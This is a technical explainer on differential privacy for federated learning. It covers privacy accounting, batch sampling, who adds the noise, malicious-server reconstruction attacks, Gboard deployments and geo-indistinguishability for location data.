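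If a phone sends the noised gradient of a single example from the 13,700-parameter model, the cosine between what the server receives and the true gradient is only about 1/117, so an attacker searching for data with a matching gradient has very little signal to guide the search. An attacker who already has a candidate trajectory can do much better by computing its gradient and looking only along that direction, where the signal is up to 1 and the noise has standard deviation 1. The privacy budget has to cover this second attacker too. For given values of σ, *q* and *T*, the budget is the same whether the model has 13,700 parameters or 100 million.

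### Adding up the privacy loss

An example from Abadi and colleagues shows how the choice of accounting method affects the result. In it, σ = 4, the target δ is 0.00001, and *q* = 0.01, so each step uses about 1% of the data. Training runs for 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data.

The naive method computes ε for one step and multiplies it by the number of steps. For a record that is definitely in the batch, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives ε of about 1.2 with δ = 10⁻⁷. But the record has a 99% chance of being left out, in which case the output depends on it in no way at all, and the attacker doesn't know which happened. Subsampling amplification is the resulting gain in privacy. A step that is (ε, δ)-private for its batch has the following guarantee for the whole dataset:

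ε′ = ln(1 + *q*(e^ε − 1)), δ′ = *q*δ

For small ε this is close to *q*ε. Here it reduces ε from 1.2 to 0.023 per step. Multiplying by 10,000 steps gives a total ε of about 229, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

Simple addition is wasteful because it assumes the worst outcome at every step. To see why that is so unlikely, consider the privacy loss of an output *o*:

*c*(*o*) = ln( Pr(*M*(*D*) = *o*) / Pr(*M*(*D*′) = *o*) )

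If *D* contains someone's record and *D*′ doesn't, a positive loss means the output suggests that the record is present, and a negative loss means it suggests that the record is absent. The sign at each step depends on the noise. Over thousands of steps, positive and negative losses partly cancel, so the typical spread of the total grows with √*T* instead of *T*. The older strong composition theorem uses this to get ε = 9.34, but it uses only each step's ε and δ and ignores the shape of Gaussian noise.

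Abadi and colleagues used that shape and got the total down to 1.26. Researchers now usually describe their method, the moments accountant, in terms of Rényi differential privacy, which measures the gap between two output distributions *P* and *Q* by the Rényi divergence:

*D*_α(*P*‖*Q*) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_{*o*∼*Q*}[ (*P*(*o*)/*Q*(*o*))^α ]

The order α is a number above 1, and higher orders put more weight on the rare outputs that reveal most. A procedure satisfies (α, τ)-Rényi DP if the Rényi divergence of order α between its output distributions on any two adjacent datasets is at most τ. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2025) uses Rényi DP as a common scale to compare Gaussian noise with noise that changes only a gradient's direction.

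Rényi losses of the same order simply add up. After *T* steps the total is *T*τ, and it converts to an ordinary guarantee by

ε = *T*τ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

Without sampling, one step of DP-SGD has τ = α/(2σ²). Sampling a small share *q* of the data multiplies this by roughly *q*², if σ is not too small and α is not too large. In the example, *q*² is 1/10,000 and there are 10,000 steps, so the total privacy loss is about the same as for one step on the full dataset with the same σ.

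The conversion is valid at every order, so the accountant tries many and keeps the smallest ε. Numerical calculation for three of them gives:

| Order α | Rényi loss over 10,000 steps | Cost of converting, ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| 33 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 1.45 |

All of these calculations describe the same training run with the same noise. ε fell from 229 to 9.34 to 1.26 only because the proofs improved. ε also grows roughly with √*T* in longer runs. After 400 passes instead of 100, it is 2.55, about twice as high for four times as many steps.

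Most accountants now in use compute the whole distribution of the privacy loss numerically and can get within a small error of the exact answer. For a run with σ = 0.5, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports an upper bound on ε of 3.43 from Rényi accounting and a tighter bound of 1.96 from a privacy loss distribution.

Keeping the batches secret accounts for a large part of the low total. In the example, each record takes part in about 100 steps. If the attacker knew which ones, the same Rényi accounting would give ε of about 15 instead of 1.26. This is a problem in federated learning because the server samples the clients, as *SoK* (2026) notes, and so knows which phones took part. Amplification from sampling can count towards protection against outsiders who see the finished model, but it gives no protection against a server that sees each phone's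 update separately.

### What the guarantee counts as one record

In their experiments, Abadi and colleagues counted two datasets as adjacent if they differed in one labelled image. A single image is a natural privacy unit when every image comes from a different person, but a single record is a poor unit for location data, as the earlier example of 200 nights at home shows.

The earlier rule that a guarantee of ε weakens to *k*·ε for *k* records left out δ, which grows much faster:

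ε_*k* = *k*ε, δ_*k* = δ · (e^(*k*ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With the figures from the example above, this gives:

| Records from one person | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 0.000045 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 12.6 | above 1 |

A δ above 1 allows the bound to fail every time, so this rule guarantees nothing at ten records. A direct analysis of DP-SGD with ten records removed at once gives a tighter bound, but ε is still above 10. The main target in the signal-map study had almost 3,500 measurements in an average week.

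A guarantee that covers one training example may not protect even a single visit. A next-location model typically uses the earlier points of a trajectory to predict the next one, so a morning stop at a clinic is part of the input for every prediction later that day. The guarantee does not cover all the other examples that contain the same stop.

User-level privacy solves this by treating all of one person's data as the unit of protection. Each phone trains on all its data, and the algorithm clips its whole update to length *C* before adding it to the other phones' updates. Someone with 3,500 points can then shift the sum no further than someone with 20. The accounting stays the same, except that *q* is now the share of phones in a round. According to *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020), McMahan and colleagues showed that this was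 feasible in federated learning with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

The drawback of user-level privacy is that the noise must hide all of one person's data, and its relative effect shrinks only when more people are included. A batch of 128 points from two phones counts as only two contributions. User-level privacy also doesn't hide what other people's phones reveal, such as an address that four people share.

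### Random sampling in the proof, shuffling in the code

Step 1 of the algorithm, in which each example enters each batch independently, is called Poisson subsampling. Most code instead shuffles the dataset, cuts it into batches of equal size and goes through them in order, so each example appears exactly once per pass. Abadi and colleagues did this for efficiency in 2016 and wrote that they assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

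Shuffling has practical advantages over Poisson subsampling. Poisson batches vary in size, which forces some software to recompile the model, and Google's TPU chips require fixed sizes. Picking random records from a dataset too large for memory is also slow. For years, practitioners usually shuffled the data but reported the ε for Poisson subsampling, as if the difference were negligible.

The privacy gap between shuffling and Poisson subsampling can be large. Chua and colleagues built a simple case in which every ordinary record contributes −1 to its batch and the target contributes +1. With shuffling, a batch of 100 ordinary records adds up to −100. The target's batch adds up to −98, or to −99 if a blank record has replaced the target. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between −98 and −100 is four standard deviations, so the attacker can usually find the target's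 batch and then only has to decide between −98 and −99. With Poisson subsampling, the attacker can't use the other records to locate the target, because each record is placed independently of the others.

For one pass of 10,000 steps with δ = 10⁻⁶, the results were as follows:

| Noise multiplier σ | ε with Poisson subsampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

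At σ = 0.5, going through the data in a fixed order that the attacker knows gives an ε of about 11.00, so the shuffling added almost no privacy. But a system that can tolerate a very large ε may need more noise with Poisson subsampling than with a fixed order.

These figures come from an artificial dataset, so they don't show how much real training leaks. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested this by auditing. An auditor runs the training many times, half with a target record and half with a blank one, and has an attacker guess which record each run used. The attacker's error rates give a lower bound on ε. For example, if the attacker detects the target in half the runs that include it and wrongly reports it in 1% of the runs that don't, ε is at least ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 3.9, ignoring δ.

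Annamalai and colleagues audited 101 combinations of settings from two well-known papers on private image and language models, using a simplified version of DP-SGD in which the attacker controls every gradient. About two thirds leaked substantially more than the ε calculated for Poisson sampling allowed. The largest gap was for a language model with a theoretical ε of 3.00 and a measured ε of 12.73. For one image model, the measured ε was only slightly higher than the theoretical one, at 6.39 compared with 6.24.

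Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training runs, in which the attacker could insert only the target's gradient and one other gradient per batch. On a set of clothing images with batches of 100, training with a theoretical ε of 1.0 had an actual ε of at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, they measured 0.96, which is within the theoretical limit. They suspect that this audit was too weak to detect the full privacy loss.

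When the attacker could insert only the target's gradient, the measured ε stayed below the theoretical one in every case. An ordinary attacker may therefore gain little from the shuffling. But differential privacy is supposed to hold against the worst case, and in federated learning someone who controls a few participating phones can insert their own gradients.

Faulty shuffling leaks more information. Some programs shuffle only within a small buffer because the dataset doesn't fit in memory. With a buffer of 1,000 out of 10,000 records, the audit measured ε = 0.29, compared with the Poisson figure of 0.1. Other programs form batches before shuffling them, which keeps neighbouring records together, and this raised the measured ε to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found the second mistake in about 290 public code files, or 2.6% of those they counted, though these files were for non-private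 training.

The simplest remedy is to keep shuffling but report ε as if the order were fixed and known. This is always valid, since shuffling never makes privacy worse, but the reported ε then includes no benefit from the random order. Another remedy is to replace shuffling with Poisson subsampling, which the Opacus library supports for datasets that allow fast random access. For larger datasets, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, set a maximum batch size well above the average, pad smaller batches with zero-weight dummy examples, and randomly drop examples from the rare batch that is too large. They account for the dropped examples with a tiny increase in δ.

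In a test on 46 million advertising records, models trained with Poisson subsampling performed about as well as models trained with shuffling at the same noise level. When both methods had to meet the same strict ε, Poisson subsampling did better, even though the accounting for shuffling was optimistic. Shuffling did slightly better when ε was large.

More recent methods keep the convenience of shuffling without its leak. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that assigns each example to one randomly chosen batch per pass, independently of the others, so batch sizes still vary a little. An attacker who knows the batches of all the other examples learns nothing from them about which batch holds the target. Privacy was similar to or better than with Poisson subsampling in practical settings, and the models were about as accurate as with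 shuffling.

Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, study a generalisation in which each example takes part in exactly *k* of the *T* steps, chosen at random. They prove that, among schemes that place each example independently, this one is best when the noise is very low or very high. With Poisson subsampling and an average of 10 participations, about one example in 70 takes part 18 times or more, and the guarantee has to cover those cases, which a fixed number of participations rules out. In tests on more than 60 realistic configurations, the scheme reduced the noise needed by up to 9.6% at low noise levels and made no difference at high ones.

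*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still use shuffled batches for efficiency. *DP-λCGD* (2026) calls it a "common but undesirable practice" to shuffle the data but compute ε as if the batches were Poisson-sampled. A reported ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the code formed its batches.

In federated learning, the server can't sample phones at random because it has to use whichever ones are available. One solution is DP-FTRL, a variant of DP-SGD that needs no privacy amplification from random sampling. It correlates the noise across steps so that much of it cancels. Its privacy guarantee depends on how often each phone takes part, which the system can limit.

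## Who adds the noise, whom it protects against and what it costs

In federated learning, the server can add noise after combining the updates, each phone can add enough noise to protect its own update, or each phone can add a small share of the total noise. All three arrangements can have the same ε, but they protect against different attackers and reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

### Noise added by the server

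DP-FedAvg is the user-level version of DP-SGD for federated learning. The server sums the clipped updates of *n* phones, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate of the sum and divides by *n*. The guarantee holds against everyone who sees the model after that, including the phones in the next round and outsiders who query the finished model.

Central differential privacy doesn't cover the server, where someone with access could run ST-GIA on the clipped updates as if there were no differential privacy. It therefore depends on the operator adding the noise and deleting the updates as promised.

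In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why Google moved from DP-FedAvg to DP-FTRL for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Google had used DP-FedAvg for a keyboard model in 2020, but without a formal guarantee, because a strong one would have required sampling phones at random.

DP-FTRL does not need random sampling because it adds less noise to the running total of all updates, which determines the model. With fresh noise in every round, the total after 1,000 rounds contains 1,000 noise vectors, and its noise is √1,000 ≈ 32 times as large as in one round. The tree version of DP-FTRL instead adds noise once to each single round, each pair of rounds, each block of four, and so on. Any running total up to round 1,000 is the sum of at most nine such blocks. A phone that takes part once affects up to ten blocks, so each block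 needs about 3.2 times as much noise for the same guarantee. The total after 1,000 rounds still has less than a third of the noise it would have with fresh noise in every round.

Google limited how often each phone took part with a timer that made the phone wait, for example, 144 hours before it could join another round.

### Noise added by every phone

In local differential privacy, each phone adds noise with standard deviation σ*C* to its own clipped update, so the guarantee also holds against the server and anyone who breaks into it.

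The cost is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 1,000 phones train the image classifier with 13,700 parameters, with *C* = σ = 1, so that one noise vector again has length 117. If the server adds one such vector to the sum and divides by 1,000, the noise in the average has length 0.12. If every phone adds its own, the 1,000 vectors partly cancel, and their sum has length 117 · √1,000 ≈ 3,700. After the division, the noise in the average has length 3.7, while the average update itself has length at most 1. For *p* parameters, the two lengths are

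server: σ*C*√*p* / *n*

every phone: σ*C*√*p* / √*n*

The two noise lengths differ by a factor of √*n*, here about 32. Adding phones reduces the noise in both cases, but much more slowly when the noise is local. Reducing the length of the local noise from 3.7 to 0.12 would take a million phones per round instead of a thousand.

Most of the extra noise isn't needed to protect against outsiders. Someone who sees only the average sees the combined noise of all 1,000 phones, which gives a far smaller ε than the target for each phone. The loss of accuracy comes entirely from not trusting the server.

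### Shares of noise and secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that Google's older system used, the server can see only the sum of the updates, so each phone can add much less noise. The phones agree on random masks that add up to zero, and each adds its mask to its update before sending it.

Suppose three phones hold the numbers 3, 5 and 2 and calculate modulo 100, so that they keep only the last two digits. Their masks are 40, 85 and 75, which add up to 200, or zero modulo 100. The server receives 43, 90 and 77. Each masked number is equally likely whatever the phone's real number is, so the server can't infer anything about the real number from it alone. The masked numbers add up to 210, which is 10 modulo 100, the sum of the real numbers.

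In distributed differential privacy, each phone adds noise with standard deviation σ*C*/√*n* before masking. The variances add, so the sum contains noise with standard deviation σ*C*, as if a trusted server had added it. In the example with 1,000 phones, each phone adds noise with standard deviation 0.032 per coordinate, and the average again contains noise of length 0.12.

The masks work only with whole numbers in a fixed range, which complicates the noise. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out a procedure for this. Each phone

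1. clips its update and multiplies it by a large constant, so that rounding will matter less;
2. rotates it at random, which spreads its length evenly over the coordinates and makes it unlikely that one of them overflows the range;
3. rounds each coordinate at random to a neighbouring whole number, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 with probability 70%;
4. adds noise from a discrete Gaussian, a bell curve that produces only whole numbers; and
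5. reduces the result modulo a fixed number and passes it to secure aggregation.

The server reverses the rotation and scaling on the sum. Rounding can lengthen an update slightly, and a sum of discrete Gaussians isn't quite a discrete Gaussian, but Kairouz and colleagues bounded both effects. In their experiments, models trained with 16 bits per parameter were nearly as accurate as models trained with noise added by a trusted server.

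Their guarantee depends on *n*, the number of trustworthy phones. It uses zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a variant with a single parameter ρ, which deployed systems often report. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if its Rényi divergence is at most ρα at every order α. Gaussian noise with multiplier σ has ρ = 1/(2σ²), the values of ρ add up over rounds, and the conversion to an ordinary guarantee is

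ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

If all 1,000 phones add their shares of the noise, one round has ρ = 0.5, or ε ≈ 5.3 for δ = 0.00001. If only 500 do, ρ rises to 1 and ε to about 7.8, so a few phones that drop out or cheat weaken privacy only slightly. If only one does, ρ is 500 and ε is about 650.

### How a malicious server isolates one phone

The server decides who takes part in a round, and it can create fake participants. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses both powers. The server picks one real phone and fills the rest of the round with fake ones. It sends out a model whose weights it has manipulated so that many neurons respond to only one or a few examples. The real phone trains this model, clips its update and adds its share of noise, while the fake phones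 send zeros without noise. Secure aggregation works as designed, but the sum is the target's update with only one share of noise.

In the 1,000-phone example, that share has a standard deviation of 0.032 in every direction. For an attacker who already has a candidate trajectory, the signal, which is at most 1, can now reach about 32 standard deviations.

To test how many fake phones the attack needs, Boenisch and colleagues simulated a round of 50 participants with 20 images each. When the target was the only real participant, they could separate 87% of its images from the rest of its batch. The share fell to 40% with ten real participants, including the target, and to zero with 40 real participants. A separated image can still be very noisy, but the manipulated weights make the same image appear in the gradients of many neurons, up to 70 out of 1,000 in one test. The researchers reduced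 the noise by grouping similar reconstructions and averaging them. They also recovered film reviews from a text model.

The noise in the image reconstructions was low. With σ = 0.1 and 100 participants, each phone's share was about 0.01, and the guarantee would have been weak even if every participant had been honest. With σ = 1 and 1,000 participants, each share is about three times as large, so the reconstructed pictures would be worse. But each share shrinks as more phones join a round, and at σ = 1 a round of 10,000 phones brings it back down to 0.01.

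Fake participants are a realistic threat. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers once put 189 of them into Gboard's training system for an experiment. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, acknowledge that a fully malicious server could defeat Google's version by adding fake phones or tampering with the exchange of cryptographic keys.

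The server can also isolate a phone without fake participants by sending the target a normal model and everyone else a model that produces zero gradients. This defeats secure aggregation on its own, but the other phones are real and still add their noise to the zeros, so distributed differential privacy holds.

### Minimum noise, verification and trusted hardware

One defence is for each phone to add more than its share, so that some protection remains even if everyone else in the round is fake. The table shows the trade-off for one round with 1,000 phones, 13,700 parameters and δ = 0.00001:

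| Noise added by each phone | ε if all phones are honest | ε if all the others are fake | Length of noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 5.3 | 650 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 98 | 0.37 |
| 0.32 | 0.48 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

No intermediate setting protects an isolated phone well while keeping the noise in the average small. Even if each phone adds ten times its normal share of noise, an isolated phone has an ε of 20 for a single round, and the noise vector in the average is already longer than the average itself can be.

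Participants could use cryptographic proofs to show that they computed their updates and noise correctly without revealing their data, but this wouldn't stop the attack. The server controls the fake phones, so it can subtract their updates and noise from the sum. Proofs that the server added everything up correctly fail for the same reason. A phone would have to verify that the other participants are real, independent people, but in most systems it communicates with them only through the server. A protocol in which the participants jointly generated noise that none of them knew would also work, but Boenisch and colleagues considered it too demanding for updates with many parameters. They concluded that people should take part only if they trust the server or if their phone adds enough noise by itself.

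Trusted hardware provides a technical basis for that trust. In Daly and colleagues' system, a phone encrypts its training data under a policy that names the exact program allowed to process it. Before uploading, the phone checks that this policy and the key management software appear in a public log. That software, which also runs in trusted hardware, releases the decryption key only to the program named in the policy. The program adds the noise inside the hardware, so the operator sees only noised models. An attacker gains nothing from fake uploads here because the program adds the full amount of noise regardless of who took part.

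The system also has to prevent an operator from repeating a round and averaging the results to remove some of the noise. If a program that publishes a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it can restart only from the encrypted backups of rounds 200 to 205.

Encrypted messages can still reveal information, for example through their length. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, looked for such leaks in how Google's platform counts users by category. In one of their attacks, an insider submits fake uploads for five apps, all on Android. A message between two machines is then 190 bytes long if the target also reports using one of these apps on Android, but 217 bytes if the target uses it on an Apple device, because that adds a new category. Anyone watching the network can see this difference in length.

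Google now adds random padding to these messages so that their length is differentially private. Bell-Clark and colleagues also propose a defence against a similar leak through memory use. They list four other leaks as open problems, including the timing of messages and the pattern in which a program reads its data. Their attacks target counting queries, and model training may leak in different ways. For now, trusted hardware makes an insider's attack much harder, but its guarantee is weaker than the mathematical guarantee of the differentially private algorithm it runs.

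### What deployed systems report

Gboard is the best-documented deployment. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, date its first formal guarantee to 2022, when a Spanish model launched with ρ = 0.81, equivalent to ε = 8.9 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The server adds the noise. The guarantee applies to each device, not each person, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet gets a weaker guarantee than the stated ε.

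Xu and colleagues compared each next-generation model with the one already in use. Accuracy here is the share of predictions that match the word the user ends up with, and the picked rate is the share of suggestions that users accept.

| Language | Previous model | Devices, estimated | ρ | Accuracy | Picked rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Word statistics | 3.2 million | 0.48 | +12.49% | +8.28% |
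| Portuguese (Portugal) | Word statistics | 0.8 million | 1.86 | +7.82% | +3.99% |
| English (US) | Neural, no DP | 13 million | 1.31 | +0.11% | −0.39% |
| English (India) | Neural, no DP | 7.7 million | 1.14 | +0.40% | +0.19% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | Neural, no DP | 16.6 million | 0.45 | +0.29% | +0.18% |

The large gains for German and European Portuguese come from replacing simple word statistics with a neural network. The other three rows are a better test of how much the noise hurts performance, and there the drop is close to zero. But Xu and colleagues first trained the new models on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds and may have hidden some of the damage from the noise.

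Large rounds explain much of the success. When the server adds the noise, accuracy depends on the noise multiplier divided by the number of phones in each round. Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54 to training with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7, which have the same ratio. The final models were about equally good, although ρ for a single participation was almost 170 times smaller with the larger rounds. However, larger rounds require each phone to take part more often. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, each phone takes part at least once every 153 rounds on average, or about 20 times in 3,000 rounds.

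By 2024, Google had launched more than 30 Gboard models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The lowest ε was for Brazilian Portuguese, where over 12,000 devices took part in each round and each device took part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every production Gboard model trained on user data now has a differential privacy guarantee, though it still relies on a trusted server.

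Google has used distributed noise for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that guesses which words a user wants to select. Hartmann and Kairouz report that, at 12 bits per parameter, distributed noise matched the accuracy of central noise. They chose the amount of noise to preserve the model's quality, which left ε "in the hundreds", almost meaningless as a worst-case bound. In tests with planted examples, though, the noise reduced memorisation by more than half. The guarantee holds against an honest-but-curious server, so its ε isn't directly comparable with Gboard's much lower figures, which rely on a trusted server.

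The 2026 system adds noise on the server and also protects against the server's operator. For an English keyboard model, Daly and colleagues report ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in production. The conversion that turns 0.81 into 8.9 gives ε of about 4.3 and 7.8, respectively. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not change noticeably. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

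The new system needs less noise because it has all the uploads before training starts and can space out each device's contributions. At 5,000 rounds and ρ = 0.232, it needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old system would have needed 9.54. So far Google has used the new system only to train models of up to 10 million parameters.

### Judging a stated guarantee

Companies choose how to report these numbers, and NIST warns that a lack of standards makes their claims hard to assess. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database. NIST published its official guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in final form in March 2025 as SP 800-226. The guidance arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common pitfalls as "privacy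 hazards".

The Google deployments show that to interpret ε, a reader also needs to know δ, the privacy unit, who adds the noise, which parties the proof assumes to be honest, and whether the figure covers a single model or everything trained on the same person's data. Google publishes most of this for Gboard, but its figures for the 2023 models leave out the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning on the same population.

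Xu and Zhang follow a common convention that calls ε = 1 strong and ε = 10 reasonable for machine learning. "Reasonable" overstates the formal guarantee at ε = 10, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The label is based mostly on experience that real attacks are much less successful than the bound allows.

### Who loses the most accuracy

Average accuracy can hide large drops in accuracy for a few people. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 phones belong to people who commute in the morning, and ten belong to night-shift workers whose updates point at right angles to the commuters' updates. After clipping, every update has length 1. The average then has a component of 0.99 in the commuters' direction and 0.01 in the night workers' direction.

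If the server adds the noise, its standard deviation in any one direction is 0.001. Both groups' signals stand out clearly, and even the night workers' signal, the smaller of the two, is ten times the noise. If every phone adds its own noise, the standard deviation is 0.032. The commuters' signal is still 31 times the noise, but the night workers' signal is only a third of it. The night workers' signal would stand out as clearly as it does in one round with server noise only after about 1,000 rounds of consistent updates.

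Clipping adds to the problem, because the people whom the model predicts worst usually have the longest updates, and those lose the most.

Experiments in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) showed the same pattern, with DP-SGD reducing accuracy more for underrepresented groups. For example, the paper's gender classifier was already less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and differential privacy widened the gap.

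The Gboard results are averages over everyone who uses a language, so they can't rule out such losses. They do show that small populations get weaker guarantees. The ρ for Portuguese speakers in Portugal was four times as high as for those in Brazil, because each phone in a smaller pool has to take part more often.

Some people's data may never reach the model. In the old system, phones were more likely to take part if they were often available, or available when few others were. Training a Japanese model used data from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices. The trusted-hardware system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally often.

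People with unusual data may also have less privacy in practice, even though the formal guarantee is the same for everyone. Boenisch and colleagues found that some images could be reconstructed much more clearly than others under identical clipping and noise. The clearest came from neurons with large gradients, and gradients tend to be large when the model's error is large. When ε is high, the data of the people for whom the model predicts worst may therefore be the easiest to reconstruct.

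## Geo-indistinguishability: noise measured in metres

Geo-indistinguishability adds noise earlier than DP-SGD does, to the locations themselves, so the phone trains on places a few hundred metres from where its owner was. The noise makes nearby places hard to tell apart, but not places in different cities. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues developed the idea in *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012) for apps that need a rough location, such as those that list nearby restaurants.

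### Privacy that weakens with distance

A randomised procedure *M* turns a true location into a reported one. It satisfies ε-geo-indistinguishability if, for any two locations *x* and *x*′ and every set *S* of possible reports,

Pr(*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^(ε·*d*(*x*, *x*′)) · Pr(*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*)

where *d* is the straight-line distance. In ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0, the allowed factor is e^ε for every pair of adjacent datasets. Here it grows with the distance between the two places.

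By Bayes' rule, an observer's odds between two places after seeing a report are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities, so the definition limits how far any report can shift those odds. To choose ε, pick a distance and the largest factor you would accept at that distance. Andrés and colleagues use a factor of 4 at 200 metres in their main example, which gives ε = ln 4 / 0.2 km ≈ 6.9 per kilometre. If an observer thinks you are equally likely to be at a clinic or at some other place, a single report can raise their belief in the clinic to at most the following:

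| Distance between the two places | Largest factor | Highest belief in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.4 | 59% |
| 100 m | 2 | 67% |
| 200 m | 4 | 80% |
| 500 m | 32 | 97% |
| 1 km | 1,024 | 99.9% |

Because the exponent ε·*d* must be a pure number, ε has units of inverse distance. The same guarantee can be written as ε = 6.9 per kilometre or 0.0069 per metre, so a value of ε can't be interpreted without its unit.

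This ε can't be compared with the ε of DP-SGD, which is a pure number and limits what the output reveals about a record's presence in the training data. Multiplying this ε by a distance gives a pure number, but one that grows with the distance, from 1.4 at 200 metres to 208 across a city 30 kilometres wide. Guaranteeing 1.4 between any two places in that city would require noise that moves each location by 43 kilometres on average, which would make the reports useless.

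Both definitions are cases of metric privacy, in which the allowed factor grows with some distance between secrets. In ordinary differential privacy, the distance is the number of records that differ, and in geo-indistinguishability it is physical distance. Researchers have also applied the idea to gradients, using the angle between them as the distance.

The guarantee limits only what a report adds to what the observer already knew. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an observer who knows that someone is at an airport but not which one. Any report accurate enough to be useful reveals the city, and therefore the airport. The same can happen within a city. If the observer knows you went to one of two hospitals five kilometres apart, then at ε = 6.9 per kilometre the guarantee allows a report to shift the odds between them by a factor of up to about 10¹⁵, so the noise barely hides which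 one you visited.

### Planar Laplace noise

The standard way to meet the definition is planar Laplace noise. If the true location is *x*, the probability density of reporting the point *z* is

ε²/(2π) · e^(−ε·*d*(*x*, *z*))

For two true locations *x* and *x*′, the ratio of the densities at *z* is e^(ε·(*d*(*x*′, *z*) − *d*(*x*, *z*))). By the triangle inequality, the two distances to *z* differ by at most *d*(*x*, *x*′), so the ratio never exceeds the allowed factor of e^(ε·*d*(*x*, *x*′)).

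The density depends only on the distance from the true location, so a phone can draw the direction and the distance separately. It picks an angle uniformly between 0 and 360 degrees, and then a distance *r* from the distribution

Pr(distance ≤ *r*) = 1 − (1 + ε*r*) · e^(−ε*r*)

Andrés and colleagues invert this formula with the Lambert W function. A simpler method works because the distance follows a gamma distribution with shape 2, the distribution of the sum of two exponential variables. The phone can draw two random numbers *u*₁ and *u*₂ between 0 and 1 and set *r* = −ln(*u*₁*u*₂)/ε. With ε = 6.9 per kilometre, draws of 0.5 and 0.4 give a distance of 232 metres. If the angle is 60 degrees from east, the phone reports a point 116 metres east and 201 metres north of the true one.

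The average displacement is 2/ε, or 289 metres in this example. One report in twenty is displaced by more than about 680 metres. The displacement has no maximum, so an occasional report will be far off.

Adding separate Laplace noise to latitude and longitude does not meet the definition with the same ε. The exponents for the two coordinates add up, so for places that lie diagonally from each other the total can be √2 times larger than the definition allows.

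Devices also have to round coordinates, and they may have to keep reports inside a city or out of the sea. Andrés and colleagues move each noised point to the nearest allowed grid point, which is safe as long as the grid and its boundary don't depend on where the user is. Limited floating-point precision weakens the guarantee slightly, but with double precision the extra noise needed to compensate is negligible.

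### Training on noised locations

In federated learning, the phone adds noise to its trajectory before training on it, then sends an ordinary gradient or model update. Zheng and colleagues use this order in their own defence, which adapts the amount of noise from round to round.

Everything the server receives is computed from the noised locations, so by post-processing the guarantee holds against every gradient inversion attack. If a phone trains on one noised point and the server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient, it recovers exactly the noised point. A malicious server that manipulates the model or fills a round with fake phones can't recover more than the noised points either. This is an advantage over distributed differential privacy, in which each phone relies on noise added by the others.

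But a noised location can still be quite accurate. With ε = 6.9 per kilometre, 86% of noised points lie within 500 metres of the true location. An attacker who recovered the noised points perfectly would therefore score 86% by the 500-metre criterion Zheng and colleagues used for ST-GIA. To lower that score to 10%, the noise would have to move points by about 1.9 kilometres on average.

The guarantee also requires the phone to add noise to every location used in training. If it left the target, which is the next point in the trajectory, without noise, the gradient could reveal the true destination. The target at one step usually becomes an input at the next, so the phone should add noise to the whole trajectory once and build its training examples from the result. If it drew new noise for each example, the attacker would get several independent reports of the same place.

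Planar Laplace noise leaves timestamps unchanged, so they still show when someone left home, how long a stop lasted and which trips recur every week. Timestamps can also help narrow down a noisy location. If a point recorded at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday is within 300 metres of an office block, a bar and a few houses, the person was probably in one of the houses.

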